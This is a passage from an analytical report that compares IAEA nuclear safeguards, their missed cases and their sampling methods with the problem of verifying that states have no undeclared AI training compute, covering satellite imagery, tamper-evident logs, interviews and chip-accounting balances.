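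Inspectors can enter a Japanese nuclear site because Japan agreed to let them in, and no comparable agreement exists for AI compute at present. The nuclear precedent is also weakest for the United States and China, the states that matter most. Both are among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which have voluntary agreements covering only selected facilities. In 2023 the IAEA applied safeguards at ten facilities across the five countries, and its conclusion concerned the material at those facilities. It has never issued a broader conclusion for the United States or China, and could not sensibly do so, since both openly keep nuclear weapons. A certificate of no undeclared compute would require both countries to accept a kind of scrutiny for AI that they have never accepted for nuclear material.

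The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for Taiwan in 2023, though it does not count Taiwan among the 74 states. An AI verifier would also want access to Taiwan, because the chipmaker TSMC is based there. The nuclear arrangement suggests that Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent such access.

Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA can check a declared reactor's spent fuel less often if it is fairly sure that the state has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium, because the fuel is no use in a bomb until the plutonium is extracted. The same approach probably wouldn't work for AI chips, because their owner could start a forbidden training run on declared chips without moving or altering them. Confidence that a state has no undeclared sites would therefore give inspectors little reason to check the declared ones less often.

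An AI verifier would also have to reach conclusions faster than the Agency does. Even Japan's took four years, and training compute growing fivefold a year would increase 625-fold in that time. Some of the Agency's delay comes from slow paperwork and thin staffing, which more money could help with. The rest may be harder to shorten, because evaluators gain confidence in a state partly by comparing its declarations over several years and checking whether its explanations hold up. A new AI verifier would have no such history for any state.

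## How often have nuclear inspectors been wrong about hidden programs?

Under the older safeguards, inspectors missed secret nuclear work in at least five countries, in some of them for about twenty years. Nobody has found a secret plant that a state built while applying an Additional Protocol, but probably few states have tried to build one. In Iraq in 2003, inspectors correctly reported no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program, though some governments dismissed their findings.

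The Agency's formal statements about the five countries were mostly true, because they covered only declared material. But readers could easily take "no diversion of declared material" to mean "no bomb program", and those who did were badly misled.

### Five missed programs

| State | Undeclared work began | Became known | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | early 1980s | 1991 | Defeat in war, then inspections with much wider powers |
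| Iran | mid-1980s | 2002 | An exile opposition group |
| Libya | early 1980s | 2003 | Its own government, after foreign intelligence services had closed in |
| South Korea | early 1980s | 2004 | Its own government |
| Syria | about 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence and an air strike |

The starting dates are approximate. Routine inspections of declared sites exposed none of the main projects.

In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In November 1990 they counted the highly enriched uranium fuel there and found all of it in place. They did not know that Iraq had spent most of the previous decade learning to enrich uranium with large magnets, partly in other buildings at the same center. Iraqi scientists were also preparing to extract the uranium the inspectors had just counted and use it in a single emergency bomb. Coalition bombing ended that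 plan in January 1991.

Intelligence agencies had done little better. The American target list at the start of the air war contained two nuclear sites, and inspectors later found more than twenty. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, but Iraqi officials still hid equipment by moving it around on trucks. They admitted the emergency bomb plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Even with this access, inspectors needed several years and some lucky defections to assemble a reasonably complete account.

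Libya did undeclared nuclear work while inspectors visited its one research reactor. In the late 1990s it began buying centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts in October 2003. Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, and in December it announced that it was giving up the program.

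Iran's centrifuge work also went back to the 1980s. In August 2002 an exile group revealed a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The next year, the Agency concluded that Iran had concealed its enrichment program for 18 years. A second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, became public in 2009 after Western intelligence services found it.

South Korea's case was much less serious. Its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, and that August, while preparing its first declaration under it, the government told the Agency about some old experiments. Scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982 and used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. The Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, which is more than ten thousand times what the South Koreans had separated. A finding of "no undeclared activities" would have been literally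 false for more than twenty years, though one with a sensible threshold, like the sample certificate for State A, would have been true throughout.

From about 2001, Syria was building a reactor in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, while inspectors visited a small research reactor near Damascus. Israel bombed the building in September 2007. According to The Jerusalem Post, Bashar al-Assad's government claimed that the site was a conventional military base. In 2011 the Agency could say only that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and it learned little more while Assad remained in power.

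Assad fell in December 2024, and his successors let the inspectors back in. On July 17, 2026, the new government wrote to the Agency about another site that Syria had never declared, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In August inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, more than seven times the 10 tonnes that the Agency uses as its benchmark for one weapon. Fuel rods made up 55 tonnes, and the rest was scrap and waste, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. In September the Agency established that Assad's government had failed to report the reactor, as well as a plant for making its fuel and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). It also considered its outstanding questions about Syria resolved, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The uranium had probably been in the country since before the bombing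 nineteen years earlier, and inspectors learned where it was only because a new government told them.

### Iraq in 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq at the end of 1998 and returned in November 2002, with authority to enter any building without notice. By March 7, 2003, the IAEA's team had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the Agency, told the Security Council that day that the team had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program.

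His inspectors had also investigated specific accusations. American officials believed that Iraq had bought aluminum tubes to make centrifuges, but the inspectors judged that the tubes were more likely for rockets. They also found that documents about an alleged purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Because this work removed some of the reasons for suspicion, it strengthened the negative finding more than another hundred visits to empty buildings might have.

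The US government was not persuaded. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television on March 16 that ElBaradei was wrong and that the Agency had consistently underestimated Iraq. Cheney was right about the 1980s, but inspectors then saw only the places Iraq showed them, so their failure was a poor guide to what they would miss once they could enter any building. They had also spent much of the 1990s dismantling the old program and knew its staff and equipment well.

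The invasion began four days later. The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, then searched the country under military occupation. It had access to captured documents and to scientists who no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, and it found no concerted effort to restart the program.

The chemical weapons inspectors could never give such a clear answer. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared, which left perhaps 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unexplained. Hans Blix, who led these inspectors, warned against assuming that the missing weapons existed, but he could not rule them out. The Survey Group found some old munitions but no stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991 and could not properly document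 the destruction. A state that scrapped 50,000 AI chips without records would leave a verifier with much the same problem, even if it was telling the truth.

### Reconstructing South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of its nuclear material that autumn. It had run a pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, for most of the time since the late 1970s. Inspectors could weigh the listed uranium, but they also had to find out whether the plant had produced any that South Africa had left out.

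The plant had closed in 1990, so the inspectors had to reconstruct its output from old operating and accounting records. South Africa supplied these and let them visit places that it had not declared. The calculation relies on the fact that enrichment moves uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, from one stream of uranium to another without creating or destroying any. A plant takes in natural uranium and turns it into a little enriched product and a lot of waste. If nothing leaks or sticks to the pipes, then:

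product = feed × (f − w) ÷ (p − w)

Here f, w and p are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the waste and the product. Natural uranium contains 0.711%. In an invented example, a plant takes in 400 tonnes of natural uranium, makes product with 90% uranium-235 and leaves 0.50% in the waste. It produces about 943 kg of bomb-grade uranium. If the waste really contains 0.45%, the plant has produced about 1,166 kg, which is 223 kg more. An error of 0.05 percentage points in old waste measurements could therefore hide enough uranium for four bombs of South Africa's design, which used about 55 kg each.

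The inspectors reported in September 1992 finding no evidence that South Africa's list was incomplete. They added that completeness is inherently difficult to check in a country with a large and long-running nuclear program.

Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. It had not told the inspectors. Their finding about the amount of material was still correct because the uranium from the bombs had gone back into the stock they were checking, though they had not known what South Africa had done with it.

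The Agency then sent weapons specialists, who traced the uranium through the records from the enrichment plant to the bomb makers and back. They also watched South Africa make its two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. The government had shredded the weapon designs and many other papers, so the inspectors could not check some of the history. The first uranium-235 balance for the enrichment plant had also shown a discrepancy. After more work on the records, the inspectors judged in 1993 that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced, given the usual uncertainties in such data. The Agency reached the broader conclusion only around 2010, nearly two decades after the first declaration.

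Inspectors in South Africa had about the best conditions they could hope for, but they could say only that the figures were consistent. They could not rule out a hidden quantity of uranium smaller than the error in their material balance. Much of their confidence must have come from South Africa's political situation. De Klerk's government had given up its bombs voluntarily, was negotiating an end to white rule, and had little reason to hide uranium.

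Inspectors tested North Korea's declaration in a similar way in 1992 and found that the country had extracted more plutonium than it admitted, Baker notes. North Korea then refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, and the inspectors never established how much more it had extracted.

### How much can a short record prove?

In a 2023 review, Baker counted seven states that pursued nuclear weapons as non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: the five in the table above, plus North Korea and Yugoslavia. None acquired a bomb while it was a member; North Korea did so several years after announcing its withdrawal. Baker also found no state that had tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, though Iraq's emergency plan came close.

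Baker treats the early safeguards and the strengthened ones as separate systems. The early system repeatedly missed secret facilities, which it was not designed to find. Experts Baker cites think its negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report them. Intelligence agencies did find Syria's reactor, but they missed the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium.

Baker calls the strengthened system nearly untested against secret weapons work. Baker found no known case in about 25 years of a state building or running a secret plant for making nuclear material while it had an Additional Protocol. Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons under both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. Inspectors used their wider access to take samples at three suspected sites there and found processed uranium at all of them. Baker counts this as a success but notes that other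 governments had supplied at least some of the tips.

In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment from its old nuclear program at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran, from 2009 to 2018. For roughly the last two of those years, Iran was provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Inspectors went to Turquzabad only after Israel's prime minister had named it in a speech, and by then Iran had emptied it. The IAEA did not certify anything false, though, because it never gave Iran the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

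One or two tests cannot distinguish a system that catches nearly every violation from one that catches half, because the weaker system would still pass a single test half the time. Most of the 75 states with the broader conclusion probably never wanted a bomb, so they do not test the system. The states under the stronger system are also not a random sample. Syria never brought an Additional Protocol into force, and Iran stopped applying its own in 2006 and again in 2021. The protocol's record may look clean partly because it deterred some governments from cheating and partly because others that might have cheated stayed out of it.

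Baker gives two reasons to think that few programs remain undiscovered. First, a state that builds a bomb usually wants others to know, because a secret weapon deters no one. Second, new leaders often reveal what old ones hid. Both arguments are fairly good for finished bombs but weaker for a small program that a government quietly dropped after a few years. They are weaker still for AI, because a state could benefit from a secretly trained model without announcing it.

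The record does justify a low opinion of inspections confined to declared sites. In Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, such inspections failed to expose large projects that ran for years. Confidence in the stronger system has to rest mostly on its wider access and better information, because the number of times it has caught someone is too small. An AI verifier would start with no record at all. (How to turn a search with known methods into a detection probability is a separate problem.)

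### What inspectors can still say about Iran

Iran's case shows that a good inventory becomes less reliable once inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of visits, seals and cameras that connects one count to the next.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. This included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Almost eighteen months have passed since the bombing began. In June 2026, the IAEA (2026) could not state the stockpile's size or composition.

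Inspectors regained some access after the first attacks, and by late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 facilities that the bombing had left untouched. The other was a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors saw only the Bushehr power plant in the three months before the Agency's board met in November. Iran argues that it cannot discuss resuming inspections while the United States threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that nothing technical prevents the inspectors from returning.

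Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Although the plant is declared, the IAEA knows hardly more about it than it would about a secret one. Earlier in 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

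The Agency says it cannot verify that Iran has not moved the uranium into a weapons program, though it has not accused Iran of doing so. If inspectors returned and found all 440.9 kg, they could restore most of what they knew about that stock. If they found only 300 kg, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble or in another tunnel.

Inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and in June 2022 Iran removed the cameras that had recorded production. The IAEA (2025) said that it will not be possible to restore continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran has made. Even if inspectors counted every centrifuge Iran showed them, they would not know how many it had kept back. Centrifuges are probably the closest nuclear parallel to AI chips, since a state can manufacture them in quantity, store them in ordinary buildings and run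 them wherever it has power.

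## Does AI training leave a lasting physical trace?

AI training leaves traces, but most of the lasting ones show only that a state had computing capacity. Evidence of how the state used that capacity tends to disappear or remain under the state's control. An AI chip that has spent three months training a model looks the same as one that has spent three months answering customers' questions. Enriching uranium, by contrast, leaves particles in the pipes and on the floor, and inspectors may still find some of them many years later.

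### How a swipe reveals old nuclear work

Environmental sampling works because every nuclear process, however tightly sealed, releases small amounts of material into its surroundings, according to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* describes how an inspector takes a pre-packed kit and wipes a surface with a cotton square 10 cm across. Any uranium on the cloth gives off too little radiation to detect, so the cloth is easy to send to a laboratory. According to the IAEA, the technique began in Iraq in the 1990s, when inspectors could not take conventional samples from a bombed nuclear facility and wiped the debris with cotton towels instead.

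Laboratories in the IAEA's network, which analyze more than 400 samples a year, test the cloth in two ways. In bulk analysis, they measure the average composition of all the material on it. This is the more sensitive method, but a few grains of enriched uranium can go unnoticed if the cloth also holds a lot of natural uranium. In particle analysis, technicians lift the dust off the cloth, spread it on a small disc and search it for individual grains of uranium. A mass spectrometer then fires a beam of charged atoms at a grain to knock atoms loose, and a magnet sorts these by mass. The IAEA is most interested in the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Uranium-235 makes up 3 to 5% of the uranium in fuel for most power reactors and around 90% in a weapon. According to the IAEA, laboratories can also tell from a particle whether the uranium has been in a reactor, which process produced it and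 how old it is.

The machines can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. A sphere of uranium oxide one micrometer across, too small to see, weighs about six trillionths of a gram and contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. Even in natural uranium, about 90 million of those atoms are uranium-235, which is more than enough to measure the isotope ratio.

Analysts then compare the result with what the state has declared. RFE/RL (2003) reported in August that samples from Natanz, in Iran, contained particles of highly enriched uranium, although Iran denied having enriched any uranium. Iran blamed contaminated equipment. Two years later, the Agency found that the evidence tended to support this for most of the particles, which had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. The samples showed what kind of uranium was at Natanz, and Iran had to explain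 it, but they could not show who had enriched it.

Uranium particles lodge in cracks, ducts and soil, and they don't evaporate or decay fast enough to matter to an inspector. Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA's sample laboratory, compared a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where some speck remains no matter how often you clean. The IAEA believes that a secret pilot plant at Varamin, in Iran, processed uranium ore from 1999 to 2003. Most of the buildings were demolished in 2004. Inspectors took samples in August 2020, 17 years after the work stopped, and still found particles of processed uranium.

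Scraping the ground did not remove the evidence at Turquzabad either. Satellite images showed earth-moving there from early November 2018, but samples taken in February 2019 contained several types of uranium. Some particles were enriched and held traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms inside reactors. The activities the Agency believes took place at Varamin could not have produced these particles, which suggests they came from material from somewhere else.

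Inspectors visited the remains of Syria's Deir ez-Zor building in June 2008, nine months after Israel bombed it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) records a tip that the building had been an unfinished reactor with no nuclear material inside. The samples nonetheless contained a significant number of natural uranium particles from human activity, the IAEA (2009) reported. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that inspectors sampled three locations connected with the reactor in 2024, 17 years after the bombing, and again found uranium from human activity. Inspectors needed other evidence to prove that the building had been a reactor. Syria had levelled the site, and inspectors did not see excavated cooling equipment that matched a reactor's until August 2026, according to the Associated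 Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

Because the particles are so hard to remove, a clean result is also informative. An enrichment plant would almost certainly have contaminated its building, so if careful swipes find no enriched uranium, inspectors have good reason to think that no such plant ever ran there. The method has limits. Iran levelled a site at Lavisan-Shian so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that the Agency later saw no point in going back to take samples.

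### What a training run leaves behind

A chip does arithmetic by switching tiny electrical currents on and off. This creates no new substance and barely changes the chip. Suppose State A runs 100,000 H100e for three months, on chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2. The computing equipment would use about 190 gigawatt-hours of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. The heat would disperse into the air or a river within days of the end of the run.

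Other traces last longer, but they differ in what they reveal and in who controls them.

| Trace | Does it outlast the run? | Does it point to AI training? | Can the state erase it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | No, though meter records may | Weakly | Yes, if it controls the records |
| Heat | For hours or days | No | It disperses anyway |
| Buildings and cooling equipment | For years | To heavy computing, not to training | Yes, but not from other countries' images |
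| Network traffic | No, unless someone records it | Strongly, if readable | It disappears anyway |
| Chips | For years | To capacity, not to use | It can move, hide or scrap them |
| Stored logs | As long as someone keeps them | Strongly | Easily, and it can forge them |
| Model weights | As long as someone keeps them | Strongly, but not to a place or date | It can delete or hide them |
| Purchase records | For years | To AI hardware, not to its use | Only its own copies |
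| People's memories | For years | Strongly, if they knew the purpose | No, but it can silence people |

Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium because they are the product the state wanted from training. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. An inspector who found the drive would know that somebody had trained the model, but probably not where or when.

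Electricity use is easier to notice but harder to interpret. A smelter can draw as much power as a large data center, and a data center draws power whether it trains models or runs them for customers. The power draw of a big training run has a pattern because thousands of chips work and pause together, but an operator could disguise it by giving idle chips pointless work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that outside measurements such as power use would likely make it difficult to tell what chips are doing if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier. Telling what they are doing might be feasible if the verifier also had temporary access to the code.

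Of the nine traces, only people's memories both identify training and can't be deleted by the state. This matters less for a certificate like State A's, which limits the number of undeclared chips, so the verifier doesn't have to prove what the chips did. If the verifier found 100,000 undeclared H100e in a warehouse, even switched off, it could refuse the certificate. But the certificate also covers the whole of 2027, and the chips may have left the warehouse before anyone inspects it.

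### Arriving after the run

If an undeclared training run ends in April and inspectors reach the building in June, they will find the violation if the chips are still there. If the state has moved the chips, the inspectors might find an empty hall with a large power connection and rows of cooling towers. The owner could say that the project ran out of money or that the chips have not arrived yet. If the owner has installed ordinary servers for a bank, even the power connection would appear to have a lawful use. Dust wiped from the floor would be the same as in any other server room.

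Nuclear inspectors also prefer to arrive early, since a late discovery may not stop a bomb. But even when they arrive late, they can often establish what happened, as at Varamin. An AI verifier who arrives late may be unable to intervene or to establish what happened, so an empty building is only weak evidence that it never held undeclared compute.

Short runs are the hardest to catch in progress. An inspector who made one surprise visit a year to a suspected building, on a random day, would have about a one-in-four chance of arriving during a three-month run. The chance would fall below 2% for a six-day run, which is how long repeating the Grok 4 run might take on all of Colossus 2's chips. Frequent visits or permanent monitoring would help, but only at buildings the verifier already suspects.

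A verifier has more time to notice a data center being built than to catch a single training run. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land for Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia in October 2023, and its first building was running in June 2025, 20 months later. A state can shorten construction by reusing an existing building. In 2024, xAI fitted out its first Colossus data center in a former appliance factory in Memphis in about four months.

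### What satellite images catch and miss

Archived satellite images are the best physical record that a verifier who arrives late is likely to have, because a state that demolishes a data center can't delete pictures of it from a foreign company's archive. Unlike uranium dust, the images are also dated.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses such images to check the claims of Khazna, a company building a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was nearing completion only around August. Khazna may have meant some other part of the structure. Images taken during construction can also show a hall's layout before the roof covers it, which may help analysts estimate how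 many rows of racks it will hold. At Colossus, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when xAI had been offered permits for 15.

According to the same study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch or following their operation. A completed site changes little from month to month, and cars in the parking lot show only that people are probably working there. Satellite images also cannot show the chips inside a building. Baker and colleagues list satellite images among the "less robust" methods that could supplement their six main layers of verification, which rely on chips, monitoring devices and people.

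Epoch AI's researchers do this kind of search to map data centers, and they usually start with a lead. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched free satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

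From above, a data center can look like a warehouse, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says that cooling is a good clue to power use, from which the researchers can estimate computing capacity and cost. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They corrected the estimate when they learned what the units were.

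Epoch AI has expanded its map quickly. At its launch in November 2025, the map covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That share has since risen slightly to 46%. In late November, the map had 99 sites, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts.

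This is impressive for a small organization using mostly public sources, but the owners of the sites it was looking for had often announced them. The increase from 15% to 46% shows that more searching finds more data centers of that kind. Epoch AI could not have worked out from satellite images alone how much it was missing, so it compares the sites it has found with a separate estimate of how many AI chips companies have sold.

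Coverage of China is especially thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

Epoch AI warns that the small sites it tends to miss could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing capacity. Some large buildings also lack the usual clues. In hot countries, the substation may be indoors. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and give off more heat. A state could still accept the extra cost to hide a site.

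Satellite images leave gaps in the history of even a site that Epoch AI has studied closely. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged the first building operational partly because the cooling fans had colored smears in the images. Satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so turning blades appear smeared. In March 2026, what looked like condensed water vapor above the towers suggested that the building was still running. Epoch AI's published timeline has no entry for the almost nine months between these two observations, long enough for a three-month training run to begin and end. The images also don't show which chips the site uses, though Epoch AI estimates that they are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

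They reveal even less about who uses a site and for what. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another Inner Mongolian data center, with an estimated 123,000 H100e, whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. Its operator, VNET, has said that the campus handles work related to training, but a state that wanted to hide a training run would not allow the operator to disclose this.

### Records that the operator cannot quietly change

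AI training leaves no reliable trace of its own, so researchers have proposed creating one. An operator could delete or rewrite an ordinary log, so the log must be tamper-evident, meaning that the operator can't alter it without the verifier noticing.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to create a lasting record of the data that enters and leaves a data center. Devices on every cable would compute a hash of the traffic, a short string of digits that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. The verifier would keep the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Months later, the verifier could choose a period and require the operator to submit its data to a secure facility, which would recompute the hashes and check the data against the work the operator had declared. The hashes would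 not match if the operator had changed the data, and failure to submit the data because it had been deleted would also be a warning.

The verifier would learn only the hashes, so the operator could keep its models and its customers' messages secret. The design strips out parts of the traffic in which an operator could hide messages. It is meant to make it infeasible to send the results of a forbidden job out secretly through the monitored cables. It does not directly stop anyone from running such a job inside the data center, and inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody used another cable or carried out a drive. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has yet shown that the system works at a frontier data center.

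Baker and colleagues describe two other sources of records. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do, and sensors could measure how much power they use, so that a verifier could check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. These records would be valuable because they would last, as uranium particles do, and would identify the work much more precisely than the particles can. But they are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress, and the chip-based records would need chips whose security both sides trust.

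None of these records would cover a data center the verifier does not know about. Cankaya and colleagues put undeclared compute "fully outside of the scope" of their design. A network device can record traffic only on the cables it is attached to, and a state hiding a cluster will not have one installed there.

Chips that report their own location would not avoid this problem, because the verifier would still need a reliable inventory of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a chip could answer messages from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. But the scheme would need newly made chips or an added processor, and someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers. A chip without the feature would not answer, and the verifier would notice the missing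 answer only if the chip was already in the inventory.

### What people remember

Interviews can reveal sites that are missing from the verifier's list. An engineer at a declared data center may have spent three months at another one, and a truck driver may remember delivering racks to an address that appears in no declaration. Inspectors can question several people separately about the same weeks and compare their answers. People who lie have to keep their stories consistent with each other, and with travel records and delivery notes, for years.

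Researchers disagree about how well interviews and whistleblower programs would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers both likely to be effective and notes that both have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues agree about the precedents but say it is unclear how effective either method would be. Interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected, and whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

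The more cautious view seems right for a state that controls its workforce tightly. Iraqi scientists could speak freely only after Saddam Hussein lost power, and Syria's fuel store became known under a new government. A state could also divide the work so that the electricians know about the building but not its purpose. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to reveal the project.

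Interviews would be most useful when combined with the other evidence. If an old satellite image shows fans turning at a building that the state calls a warehouse, inspectors know whom to question and about which months. Without such a lead, they would have to choose interviewees from everyone in the country who has installed a server.

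## Can counting chips replace searching for data centers?

A verifier who counts chips can detect a possible hidden cluster without knowing where it is. If State A bought two million AI chips and can show inspectors only 1.8 million, the other 200,000 have broken, left the country or gone to an undeclared site. The verifier can ask for an explanation before anyone finds a suspicious building. Many proposals therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for data centers. This approach is sound but needs good records, and the history of American export controls suggests that nobody's records are yet good enough to support a limit of 100,000 H100e.

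### Why start at the factory?

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state that had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters, linked over a network, might together do a training run that needs 100,000 H100s. Even if splitting up the run made it 30% more expensive, a government set on cheating could afford it. Searching buildings is also wasteful, because most data centers do other work. AI used less than a fifth of data centers' electricity in 2024. Some data centers that do other work run classified government networks that no state would want inspectors to see.

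All twenty clusters would still need chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 factories that are necessary for making AI chips, compared with hundreds or thousands of medium-sized and large data centers. A verifier with staff at those factories could record each new chip before anyone could hide it. The same paper also recommends watching data center construction, but says chip tracking would probably be more reliable.

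### The balance equation

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

unaccounted-for stock = chips made or acquired − chips declared − chips destroyed − chips failed

Only declared chips that inspectors have checked should count, because otherwise a state could make the totals match by listing chips it does not have. Chips that the state has resold abroad are subtracted from the total acquired. Suppose State A has acquired 2,000,000 H100e. Inspectors have confirmed 1,850,000 at declared sites, and another 120,000 have failed or been scrapped. That leaves 30,000 unaccounted for.

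To check for missing material at a plant, nuclear accountants take the amount that was there at the start, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is there now. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". At a plant that handles powders and liquids, it is almost never zero, even if everyone is honest. Scales and chemical analyses are slightly off, some plutonium sticks to the pipes, and some leaves with the waste in amounts that nobody knows exactly. The difference can even be negative, which means that inspectors measured more material than the records predicted. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant was 206 kg short after about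 25 years of operation. A few months later it recalculated and cut the figure to 59 kg.

Chips ought to be easier to account for, because inspectors can count them one by one and read their serial numbers. If the register were perfect, it would match the count exactly. Errors come from paperwork rather than from weighing. An invoice may list servers but not the number of chips in them, a customs code may cover both AI servers and ordinary ones, and a technician may throw away a dead chip without telling anyone.

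Small percentage errors matter because the totals are large. Suppose the verifier's typical error is 2% on State A's acquisitions, 1% on its declared chips and 10% on the chips that failed or went for scrap. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(40,000² + 18,500² + 12,000²) ≈ 46,000 H100e

Even if State A were hiding nothing, the balance would be off by 30,000 or more, in either direction, about half the time. Its gap of 30,000 is therefore no reason to accuse it, but doesn't rule out hidden compute either. If State A were hiding 100,000 H100e, the balance would still be 30,000 or less about 6% of the time.

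The problem gets worse as the stock grows. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If State A's stock grew at that rate and the percentage errors stayed the same, the combined error a year later would be about 150,000 H100e. The balance would then miss a hidden 100,000 H100e about a third of the time, counting a gap of 30,000 or less as a miss.

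### What export controls show about tracking

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the best available test of how well a highly motivated government can keep track of AI chips, although nobody designed them as an accounting system.

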